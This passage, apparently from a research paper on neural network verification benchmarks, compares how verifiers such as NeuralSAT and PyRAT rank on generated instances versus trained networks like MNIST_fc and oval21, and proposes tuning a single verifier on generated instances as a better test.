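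Troxell and colleagues ran the same five verifiers on MNIST_fc and oval21. The rank correlation between the total on generated instances and the number solved is 0.2 for MNIST_fc and 0.3 for oval21. The rankings on the two trained families also differ from each other, with a correlation of −0.2. With five verifiers, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

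Totals over nine constructors may hide a closer match, since some of these networks have little in common with image classifiers. The exact-radius networks are the most similar to MNIST_fc, because both consist of fully connected ReLU layers. Yet NeuralSAT did best on the exact-radius instances (27 of 31) and worst on MNIST_fc (35 of 90), while PyRAT tied for last on the exact-radius instances and came first on MNIST_fc. The rank correlation is −0.89. A correlation this strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the time limits differed, so this doesn't prove that the rankings conflict, but it is a good reason not to predict one from the other.

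A better test would compare versions of a single verifier rather than different verifiers. A researcher could tune a verifier on generated instances and then measure whether it solves more instances on trained networks not used for tuning. Hoos and colleagues used the same kind of test for their selected SAT instances. If the tuned version improved on both sets, designers could justify using that generator to fill gaps in hardness. Until then, they can publish generated instances as a separate test of correctness and specific abilities, and exclude them from the estimated solve rate for real networks.
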